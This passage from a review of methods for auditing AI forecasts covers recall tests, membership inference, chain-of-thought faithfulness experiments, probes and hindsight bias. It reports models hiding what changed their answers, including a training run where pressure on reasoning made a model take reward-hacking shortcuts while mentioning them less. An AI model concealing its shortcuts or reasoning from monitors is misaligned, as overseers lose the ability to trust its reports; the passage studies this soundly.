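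To see whether memory could explain this, Izadyar asked the same model whether each currency had risen or fallen in each month, and built a "pure hindsight portfolio" from the answers. The portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, and almost all its gains came between 2008 and the model's training cutoff in October 2023. The training data may have covered the years before 2008 less fully, and it included nothing from after the cutoff.

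The strategy's returns tended to move in the opposite direction from the hindsight portfolio's, and the strategy stayed profitable after a correction for this link. If it had relied on the same memories, the two should have risen and fallen together, so this is good evidence that GPT-4o wasn't just replaying the monthly movements it could recall. Unlike LAP, the benchmark uses the recalled answers themselves, not only how readily the model gives them.

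The benchmark still includes only what one query could bring out, so it can't rule out memories from before 2008 that the query missed. The strategy also worked best when it averaged three to five years of news, which makes it better suited to slow trends than to monthly movements. If GPT-4o had a general impression that a currency did badly for a decade, it might have interpreted news about that currency more negatively. This bias could improve the strategy without making it resemble the hindsight portfolio.

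Izadyar's other tests are weaker. GPT-4o guessed the year of each release correctly about 5.7% of the time on average, not far above the 3.4% expected from picking one of 29 years at random. This makes it unlikely that the model recognised individual releases, but it could still have used a general impression of a currency without identifying the date. Another test compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose cutoff was two years earlier, and found no significant divergence after that cutoff. But the regression compared the average level of the two models' signals, not how well the signals predicted returns. Later knowledge could have raised the signal for some currencies and lowered it for others without changing the average.

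### Membership inference

Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so another way to look for memory is to measure those probabilities. Methods called membership inference do this to guess whether a particular text was in the training data. If they worked well, a tester could discard forecasts about events that the training data probably covered.

In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested five of these methods on share forecasts from seven fairly small models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. For each date, they measured how often a model whose training had covered it scored higher than one whose training hadn't. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the raw scores reached up to 0.99.

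But the scores mostly distinguished one model from another. Suppose one model has a 2023 cutoff and scores about 0.8 on every text, while another has a 2021 cutoff and scores about 0.3 on every text. For any date in 2022, the higher score picks out the right model, even though neither score depends on the date. When the researchers compared each score with the same model's usual scores, success fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

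They also built a combined score that included the time between the date and each model's cutoff. That feature alone separated the two groups perfectly, but only because the researchers had used the same cutoffs to decide which dates counted as covered. The perfect separation is therefore not evidence that the score can detect which dates a model's training covered.

Filtering out suspect forecasts didn't improve trading results either. Dropping the weakest model worked better than any of the filters. The first version reported a 49% improvement, but Roy and colleagues withdrew that result after finding, among other errors, that they had charged trading costs to the rival strategies and not to their own. The new result doesn't show that filtering is useless, because the study covered only 277 trading days and would have needed about 862 to detect an effect of the size observed.

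Gao and colleagues' recall test avoids both errors. It uses a single model, so differences in scale between models can't affect it, and it calculates LAP without the cutoff date.

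## Tests of whether written reasoning produced the answer

Recall tests show which outcomes a model remembers, but the model may still reach its forecasts of those outcomes by reasoning. Researchers who study whether written reasoning produces the answer mostly use exam questions, which let them control what information the model gets. They plant a clue in the question, alter the reasoning, or examine the model's internal state before it writes anything.

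### Planting a hint

In a hint experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researchers attribute the switch to the hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

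Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces hint-based tests to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that hints could sway models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39%. When further training made a model exploit hints more, the model mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

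Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 exam questions. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, an answer key in the question's metadata, a claim about what the automatic grader expects, an answer from a stolen key, and a reordering that always put the target option first. With the first five hints, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size.

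DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judges used different criteria.

Some switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on a second try. The reordering produced only 186 switches, but if chance produced as many under every hint, it would explain over a quarter of the 650 switches that followed the supposed earlier answer. In those cases, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would have been faithful.

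Young also searched for hint-related words in the models' reasoning drafts and in the final answers shown to users. The words appeared in about 87.5% of drafts and 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, though a short final answer leaves out most of the draft anyway. Either way, an auditor who reads only the explanation published with a forecast could miss a leak that is explicit in the draft.

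### How much depends on the judge

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A simple search for telltale phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. A pipeline that counted any case with such a phrase as faithful and sent the rest to a panel of three models gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%, because it had to judge in each case whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it.

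The overall rates hide much larger differences between hints:

| Hint | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Professor's opinion** | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| **Supposed earlier answer** | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| **Answer key in metadata** | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| **What the grader expects** | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| **Stolen answer key** | 88.4% | 79.4% |

A faithfulness rate means little unless readers know the criterion used to judge faithfulness. Using Sonnet's figures, Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, such as an expert's opinion, but under the pipeline, the expert's opinion is the hint they acknowledge most. Young also describes the ranking of models as stable across the two classifiers, but Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

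### Removing or falsifying the reasoning

Perturbation tests change a model's written reasoning but keep the question the same. If the answer depends on the reasoning, removing the reasoning or adding errors to it should change the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it or rewording it. The effect on the answers varied greatly from task to task.

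Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran two such tests on five small models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. The models decided whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from its premises. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with either three dots or a version that GPT-5 had lightly edited to imply the opposite answer. The table shows averages over the five models.

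| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed: reasoning removed | Answers changed: reasoning falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anachronisms** | 1 point | 7% | 68% |
| **Social judgements** | 0 points | 1% | 18% |
| **Sport** | 9 points | 24% | 36% |
| **Logic** | 10 points | 6% | 32% |

Cox and colleagues take the small effect of removal as evidence that the models had their answers before they wrote the reasoning. The logic results make this doubtful, because reasoning raised accuracy there by about 10 points, yet removing it changed only 6% of answers. The test used only questions that the models had got right, which favours easy ones, and a model given three dots in place of its reasoning can still work out the answer at that point. The test therefore shows that the models could manage without their written reasoning, but not that they had ignored it.

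An answer that changes when someone falsifies the reasoning may still have come from knowledge the model already had. On questions about anachronisms, for example, models hardly needed to reason, but they accepted false reasoning about two-thirds of the time.

Perturbation tests also work poorly when an argument has many loosely connected steps. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 detection methods on over 1,000 pieces of model reasoning that two experts had labeled as faithful or not. Methods were scored from 0 to 100 by F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the unfaithful cases and raises few false alarms. Averaged over four models, adding mistakes to the reasoning beat random guessing by 27 points on algebra problems but by only 4 on biology questions. In algebra, one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. A forecast is more like the biology questions,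 since it often rests on several separate considerations, and removing any one of them may change the forecast little.

Models that judged the whole text mostly did better, scoring from 42 to 79. But the experts had also worked from the text, looking for signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations, so they couldn't have labelled a fluent argument as unfaithful if the model had relied on a memory that left no trace in it.

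### Whether an unmentioned hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments test only whether a model reports what influenced its answer. Written reasoning compresses a huge calculation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete but still reflect part of what the model did.

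Researchers gave hints to three small models on three sets of questions, and the usual test marked at least 80% of the models' reasoning as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the reasoning that had failed. Replacing it with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. They also retrained the models to unlearn single steps of the reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the reasoning they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

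Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted option:

direct effect = *p*(hint, original reasoning) − *p*(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, hinted reasoning) − *p*(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose the model gives the hinted option a 10% probability at first. If adding the hint to the prompt raises that to 40%, the direct effect is 30 points. If the prompt instead includes only the reasoning the model wrote when it had the hint, and the probability rises to 50%, the indirect effect is 40 points. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three models on every task, although the reasoning hadn't mentioned the professor. When the hint was the answer in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger.

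This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer, but reasoning can do that and still mislead its reader. If the hint led the model to list only arguments for option C, those arguments would have an indirect effect, and the reader still wouldn't learn why the model had chosen them, which is what an auditor looking for leaked outcomes needs to know.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 answers to each question, to see whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. If *n* of the answers follow the hint and *c* of those mention it, the chance that a random *k* of them include at least one mention is

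1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor's opinion, this reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at *k* = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. It hardly rose for any of the three when the hint was in the metadata. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness and the flat results as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

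The difference may mean less than that. If a model mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its answers, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 0.89. If it almost never did, the curve would stay flat. The study's judge was also poor. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, it found only 31% of the real ones, and false reports add up as *k* grows. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their three-dots and unlearning tests on reasoning that contained no hint-related words, and their conclusions held, which makes those results more reliable than the sampling ones.

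Repeated sampling could still help an auditor of forecasts. If a model reveals a remembered outcome in one rationale out of ten, an auditor who reads only one rationale will probably miss it, but one who reads 30 for the same question will probably find it.

### Finding the answer before the reasoning starts

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something about a model from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last point in the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They averaged them over training questions that the model went on to answer yes, and again over those it answered no. The difference between the averages is a direction:

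*w* = average for yes − average for no

For a new question, the more closely the activations point along *w*, the more strongly the probe predicts yes. The probe's score is how often it rated a question that the model later answered yes above one that the model later answered no, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score over the five models was 0.996 on both anachronisms and social judgements, 0.91 on sport and 0.75 on logic. The probe did worst on the task where written reasoning helped most, as we would expect if the models worked out those answers while writing.

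To test whether this direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of *w* to the activations at every word the model wrote. This steering reversed correct answers more often than adding a random vector of the same size did. One model that had correctly rejected a sentence about sport accepted it after steering, with the explanation that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

Steering more often produced incoherent reasoning than invented support of this kind. In a sample of 200 answers that steering had made wrong, GPT-5-mini found false premises that supported the conclusion in 47, true premises that didn't support it in 40, and false premises that didn't support it in 108. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" directly. The result shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that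 the model normally decides first and then writes reasoning to justify its decision.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, combined probes with hints. They tested Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 4B on questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks. The hints were an expert's opinion, an answer already written in the model's name, and an answer in the metadata. A model that gives the hinted answer may have followed the hint, or it may have chosen that answer anyway. Testers face the same uncertainty when a forecast matches a past outcome. In a hint experiment, though, they can resolve it by running the question without the hint, and the researchers used the results of this check to train their probes.

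They kept only reasoning in which a keyword search found no mention of the hint. Before the model wrote anything, the probes could predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer, scoring between 0.65 and 0.82 on the same scale. These early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read all the reasoning, at the narrower task of separating answers that followed the hint from answers that merely agreed with it. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano for all three models. GPT-5-nano is small, so a stronger model might close some of this gap.

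Other probes predicted which option the hint had named. For Qwen3-8B, on one benchmark with the expert's opinion as the hint, they were right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and right 95% of the time near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it settles on an answer. But the probes could also identify the hinted option when the model had rejected it, so finding an outcome in a model's activations would show that the model had the information, but not that it used it.

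An answer that forms early can also be sound. One of Cox and colleagues' questions is whether a sentence about a man speaking into his iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima is anachronistic. Answering it doesn't require step-by-step reasoning, and an explanation written afterwards would still be correct. A forecaster that knows the builder's record and the state of the budget might likewise put the bridge's chance of reopening at 80% before it writes anything. The forecast would be fair even though the rationale was post hoc.

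The results are also much weaker for a model trained to reason at length. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Cox and colleagues' probes scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed answers barely more than random pushes did. They suspect that such models work out more of the answer in the written reasoning itself. If that is right, post-hoc reasoning could be less common in today's leading forecasting models than in the small models these experiments mostly used.

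### When training puts pressure on the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing without improving the behaviour behind it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google looked at how often a model took shortcuts to a high score, and how often its reasoning mentioned them, in a small training run that put direct pressure on that reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

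During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

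The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so disclosure fell much less than the use of suspicious words. Anyone monitoring the run by counting those words would have seen a large apparent improvement, even though the behaviour got slightly worse.

*TEMPO* creates a similar pressure by rewarding a forecasting model for listing few leaked facts. Google's result therefore strengthens the concern that such a model could learn to use remembered outcomes without listing them. This would be harder to notice than in Google's run, where the finished solutions showed signs of shortcuts.

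### From hints to remembered outcomes

None of these experiments used forecasting questions. Their methods are easiest to apply to leaks in search results, because a leaked page is much like a hint. Researchers can remove the page from the prompt, see whether the forecast changes, and check whether the rationale cites the page. El Lahib and colleagues have already run forecasts with and without such pages and asked for a rationale each time, so most of the material for this test should exist.

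An outcome stored in the model's weights is harder to study because there is no simple way to remove it for a second run. The closest method is unlearning, which Zaman and Srivastava used on single steps of reasoning. A researcher could retrain a model to forget, for example, that a bridge reopened, and then ask for the forecast again. But the retraining might also damage background knowledge that the model could fairly use, or leave traces of the outcome that still affect the forecast.

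Remembered outcomes also differ from hints in ways that could make models less likely to mention them. The hints in Young's experiment pointed to wrong answers, while a remembered outcome is usually right. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds for memories, ordinary hint experiments overstate how often a forecasting model would acknowledge what it remembers. A hint is also a sentence the model can cite, whereas a general impression that a company did badly that year has no source to name, so a rationale could omit it without concealing anything.

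Li and colleagues collected forecasts that were suspiciously accurate even though their rationales contained no facts from after the forecast date. Leaked knowledge that the rationales left out is a realistic explanation, because hint experiments show that written reasoning can omit what changed an answer. However, those experiments can't show how many of the forecasts were affected by leaks.

An older model that can't know the outcome could help test a single rationale. Suppose a model forecasts 95% for the bridge, and the older model reads the same rationale and answers 65%. The rationale alone then didn't justify 95%, at least to the older model. The older model may be less able to follow a good argument, so a fair test would first measure the usual gap between the two models' forecasts on questions whose outcomes neither could have known. Even a small gap wouldn't rule out leaked knowledge,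 because the first model's knowledge of the outcome might have influenced which facts it included.

Zhang and Stadie's twin models could supply the labels for a probe. The difference between the twins' forecasts shows where the planted outcomes had an effect, much as a run without the hint does. Researchers could train a probe on the informed twin to identify the questions where this happened, then test it on a different set of planted outcomes. Training it on ordinary questions from before and after a model's cutoff would be a mistake, because the probe could succeed just by detecting the date. A probe trained on planted documents might also miss memories from ordinary training, and outsiders could use it only on models whose activations they can read.

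Even if such a probe matched Mirtaheri and Belkin's best results, it would be too weak to judge single forecasts. Suppose that one forecast in ten depends on a leak and the probe has an AUC of 0.8. If its readings for leaked and honest forecasts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the leaks will also flag about 12% of the honest forecasts. Out of 100 forecasts, it would flag about 5 leaked ones and 11 honest ones.

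## Judging forecasting ability from explanations

Even without leakage, a rationale might be a poor guide to how well its author forecasts. The best evidence on this comes from people who explained their forecasts before anyone could have known the outcomes.

### Sixty patterns in human rationales

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for events such as a resumption of the six-party talks with North Korea, and could add a written rationale. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales, with a median length of 35 words.

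The researchers drew up 60 patterns of reasoning, called Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted in advance how each would relate to accuracy. They expected forecasts to be more accurate when the rationale used how often similar events had happened, and less accurate when it relied on gut feeling or oversimplified. GPT-4o rated every rationale 0, 1 or 2 for each pattern. A regression then combined the ratings into a single score, with weights learned from other rationales.

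The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. For a single forecast, they subtracted its Brier score from that of the crowd forecast, which was the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts on the same question. For a forecaster, they averaged the person's standing relative to other participants over a season, including only people with at least ten rationales.

The combined score correlated with accuracy at *r* = .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters. The correlations for older methods, which mostly counted words of different kinds, were .06 and .39. More than 90% of the statistically significant correlations for individual patterns were in the predicted direction.

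### What these correlations permit

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. The score therefore accounts for about 3.6% (.19²) of the variation in accuracy among single forecasts and 26% (.51²) among forecasters.

Another way to read a correlation is to compare two cases and bet on the one with the higher score. If both measures follow bell curves, the chance of winning is

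1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

This picks the better of two forecasts 56% of the time and the better of two forecasters 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A rate of 56% is too low to settle whether a particular forecast was sound. The 67% rate would be useful for deciding whom to consult, but it requires ten or more rationales from each person.

Chance explains part of the difference. An event correctly given a 10% probability still happens one time in ten, and the forecast then scores badly however good the reasoning was. Averaging over many questions removes much of this noise, so the low figure for single forecasts doesn't mean that reasoning hardly matters. The measure for forecasters also rewards people who keep updating their forecasts while a question is open, so some of the .51 may reflect diligence.

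The score identifies weak forecasts much better than strong ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score, the lowest group's average Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and the third-lowest group's was 0.04 worse. Accuracy rose by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three.

A forecaster's track record, when there is one, is more informative than the marker score. In comparisons between seasons, accuracy in the previous season correlated with current accuracy at .70, explaining 49% of the variation. The marker score correlated at .55, explaining 30%. For single forecasts, though, the marker score correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy than the track record did, at .16 compared with .13.

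### What human readers rewarded

In the last season, other participants rated the usefulness of some of the rationales on a five-point scale. Among the 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, the average rating had a correlation of only .07 with forecast accuracy, compared with .23 for the marker score. The ratings therefore accounted for 0.5% of the variation in accuracy, and the marker score for 5.3%.

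Readers gave longer rationales higher ratings. The square root of the word count correlated at .62 with their ratings but at −.03 with accuracy. Readers also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a poor forecast once the researchers controlled for the other patterns. They agreed little with each other, with an average Cohen's kappa of .24 between pairs, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

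The comparison isn't quite fair to the human readers, though. GPT-4o saw the question, the date and the forecast, while the readers saw only the rationale. The marker with the largest positive weight was whether the rationale fitted the forecast, which nobody can judge without seeing the forecast. Part of the marker score's success may therefore come from the forecast rather than the rationale. Asking GPT-4o to rate forecasts without their rationales would show how much.

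### A scorer that may have known the outcomes

GPT-4o could also have learned how the questions resolved, because its training data ran to October 2023 and the tournament ended in 2015. One prompt contained a 2% forecast that the six-party talks would resume before January 2014. If GPT-4o had learned that they didn't, it might have rated the reasons for that forecast more highly. GPT-4o's leaked knowledge would then have affected the rating, even though the forecaster didn't know the outcome.

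Karvetski and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 42,809 rationales from a later study, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, too late for GPT-4o to have learned the outcomes in training. They kept the weights they had calculated from the old tournament.

| | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| **Tournament, all rationales: markers** | .19 (3.6%) | .51 (26%) |
| **Tournament, rated rationales: markers** | .23 (5.3%) | .50 (25%) |
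| **Tournament, rated rationales: human readers** | .07 (0.5%) | .40 (16%) |
| **Questions from 2025: markers** | .16 (2.6%) | .46 (21%) |
| **Questions from 2025: human readers** | .19 (3.6%) | .33 (11%) |

The table gives each correlation with accuracy, followed by the share of the variation in accuracy it explains. The marker score predicted accuracy nearly as well on the new questions, so remembered outcomes can't explain most of its success, though they may have contributed a little. The drop from .19 to .16 doesn't measure that contribution, because forecasts in the later study were ranges of values instead of probabilities, and accuracy was scored by rank.

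Human readers did slightly better than the markers on single forecasts this time, although their ratings followed length more closely than they followed any of the markers. The markers' large advantage in the tournament may have depended on its rating instructions or on hiding the forecasts from the readers.

### Grading the rationales of models

The evidence for models is thinner. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects forecasts on open prediction-market questions before anyone knows the outcomes. For a sample of 100 events, Claude Sonnet 4 graded the models' rationales from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria: the choice of sources, the evidence taken from them, how well the rationale combined that evidence, how well the forecast followed from it, and how the rationale handled uncertainty.

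GPT-5 had the highest average grade, 3.88, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, 2.68. The largest differences were in combining evidence and in turning the reasoning into a forecast. Human raters who graded 170 of the rationales differed from Claude Sonnet 4 by an average of 0.42 points, so the model grades much as people do. But people's grades may also be a poor guide to accuracy.

Yang and colleagues compare grades with accuracy only model by model. Across the 11 graded models, average grade and Brier score correlate at about −.87 in the published figures, so models with better grades also tended to forecast better. Without the three lowest-graded models, the correlation weakens to about −.61, and only eight models remain. A more capable model probably both writes better and forecasts better, so even a strong correlation across models wouldn't show that GPT-5's best-explained forecasts were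 its most accurate.

Other results suggest that the rationale and the forecast may be only loosely connected. A prompt that made the models set out their reasoning in more detail changed no model's Brier score by more than 0.02. The models also forecast almost as well from current market prices alone as from prices and news together. A model can therefore discuss the news at length in its rationale while its forecast mostly follows the price.

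One case shows how hard it can be to tell from explanations which forecast will be more accurate. Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, the market probability of a draw was 15%. GPT-4o raised this to 20%, citing Madrid's new coach and uncertain line-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it to 13% because Al Hilal's top scorer was injured. The models had the same sources, and both arguments are sensible.

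*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) studied what such rationales mention. Seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 men's World Cup, with and without web search. Another model labelled the kinds of evidence in 1,456 rationales, and people checked 196 of them. With search, rationales mentioned recent form 68 percentage points more often, betting odds 60 points more often, and injuries or line-ups 53 points more often. Unsupported generalities appeared 18 points less often.

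The forecasts improved much less than the explanations. The average Brier score, which here runs from 0 to 2, fell from 0.535 to 0.512. Anyone who compared only the explanations would probably have expected a larger gain.

Schröder and colleagues warn that their labels don't show which information influenced a forecast. A rationale might mention an injury that didn't affect the forecast, or leave out the odds that determined it. Finding out requires experiments like those that test whether reasoning is faithful, such as removing the odds and asking for a new forecast.

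### Why markers may fail on models

Karvetski and colleagues tested their markers only on human writers, and there is good reason to doubt that the results apply to language models. The markers mainly identify weak rationales, such as a hunch with no evidence or an explanation that reduces a complicated situation to one cause. Language models seldom write like that, even when they forecast badly. If nearly all of their rationales would fall in the upper groups, the markers would do little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

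A standard formula shows how much a narrower range of scores can matter. If the scores vary only *u* times as much as before, and the relation to accuracy is otherwise the same, the correlation becomes

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = .51 and *u* = 0.5, the correlation falls to .28, and the share of variation explained falls from 26% to 8%. For single forecasts, that share would fall from 3.6% to about 0.9%. The real drop could well be larger, because the formula assumes the relation is equally strong across the whole range, when it is strongest at the weak end, which models would be missing.

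Fluency also breaks a link that probably holds for people between citing specific evidence and forecasting well. A person who writes that only two of a builder's last ten repairs finished on time has usually looked up the builder's record, which could also improve the forecast. A model can easily write such a sentence without checking the record, and in support of any forecast.

When the model knows the outcome, the accuracy of its forecast no longer depends on the quality of its reasoning. Li and colleagues' clean rationale about a ceasefire in Ukraine would probably score well for its historical comparison, whether or not the model remembered the events of 2023. The markers would penalise a model that remembered the outcome and said it was certain, even though its forecast would be nearly perfect.

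Leakage could make the markers seem to predict accuracy better than they do. If a backtest compares several models, the newer ones may both write more careful rationales and remember more of the outcomes. Their rationales would then score higher and their forecasts would be more accurate, even if the reasoning contributed nothing to the accuracy. A fair test would compare forecasts from a single model, using only questions that resolved after its training cutoff. The model scoring the rationales would also need a cutoff before those questions resolved.

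### Readers who know how it turned out

People who review a backtest usually know the outcomes, which affects their judgement of the explanations. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave students short descriptions of real events, each with four possible outcomes. One event was a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the description. Others also read a final sentence stating how the event had ended, and for most of them that sentence was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

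Students who hadn't read an ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21% among students who hadn't read an ending and 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. In all 24 such comparisons in the experiment, students who had read an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

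The ending also changed which facts seemed important. For example, the students read that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who had read of a British victory rated this fact's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. Someone grading a rationale must likewise judge whether it picked out the facts that mattered.

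On average, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds people assigned to it in hindsight. If the same happened with the bridge, a reader who in March would have given it a 60% chance of reopening would think, after it reopened, that the March evidence had justified 75%. A 95% forecast based on leaked knowledge would then seem 20 points too high instead of 35. Hindsight can therefore make a reader less suspicious of the forecasts that leakage has improved.

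Fischhoff also asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. They still overestimated what they would have known, much as models do when told to ignore later information. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the study and one success. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people tried to disregard the ending, using 890 participants.

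A related error, outcome bias, is judging the quality of a decision by its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to students, who understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In the first experiment, 20 students judged 15 medical cases in which only the result and the person who decided varied. Nearly half thought a decision was better when the treatment succeeded than when the same treatment failed.

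In one gamble, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which has an expected value of $240. On a scale from −30 to +30, students rated the same decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 participants and found outcome bias again.

Knowing the result of an event can change how good a forecast's explanation seems. The match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal ended 1–1, which makes GPT-4o's remarks about the new coach and the line-up look perceptive and Gemini's confidence in Madrid look careless. Yang and colleagues' human raters may have been influenced in the same way. The researchers hid the models' names and the automatic grades from the raters, but don't mention hiding the results of the events.

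### Models that judge or learn from outcomes

Using a model as the judge doesn't avoid hindsight bias. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues that repeated an experiment on hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility and found a much larger effect in language models than in people.

Nakayashiki's own experiment tests whether models learn the wrong lesson from bad luck. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could use either of two tools, and a log of at least 180 past runs for each tool showed which was more reliable. The agent used one of them, and the experimenter decided whether the run succeeded. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh copy of the same model read the log, the result and the lesson, then chose a tool for the next run.

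If the better tool had worked in 216 of 240 runs, one more failure should hardly matter, because it would lower the success rate only from 90% to 89.6%. But after the better tool had failed by chance, models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they read the lesson drawn from that failure, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead.

Some of these choices may have been reasonable. If the log didn't include a statement that failures were independent of each other, the tool might really have developed a fault. The lesson's effect was 18 percentage points in those cases, compared with about 4 when the log included the statement. The effect was as large as 35 points for one of the 11 models, while for five others, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the results ruled out an effect of 10 points or more. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect.

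The result is partly due to the instruction for writing lessons, which included a request for ways to recover after a failure. The worse tool's share fell to 3.1% with a single neutral instruction that covered both successes and failures and let the model answer that nothing needed to change. Instead adding a note to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the share to 7.5%.

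Forecasting systems that learn from their past questions could make the same mistake. If a system gave the bridge a well-reasoned 60% chance of opening and it stayed shut, the system might adopt a rule to distrust builders' promises, even though events given a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten. People and models would do better to grade past rationales before learning the outcomes.

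### One accurate forecast with a good rationale

A single success proves little, as an invented example shows. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 40% chance that a model is a skilled forecaster, a 40% chance that it is a poor one, and a 20% chance that it remembers the answer. A skilled forecaster lands on the right side of 50% in 75% of cases, a poor one in 55%, and a model that remembers the answer in 98%. Whether or not the forecast is right, the rationale looks good 60% of the time if the model is skilled or remembers the answer, and 50% of the time if it is a poor forecaster.

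The model then gets the question right and gives a good rationale. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of seeing both, and rescaling so that the results add up to 100%, gives the auditor's new view:

| | Before | Chance of a right answer and a good rationale | After |
|---|---|---|---|
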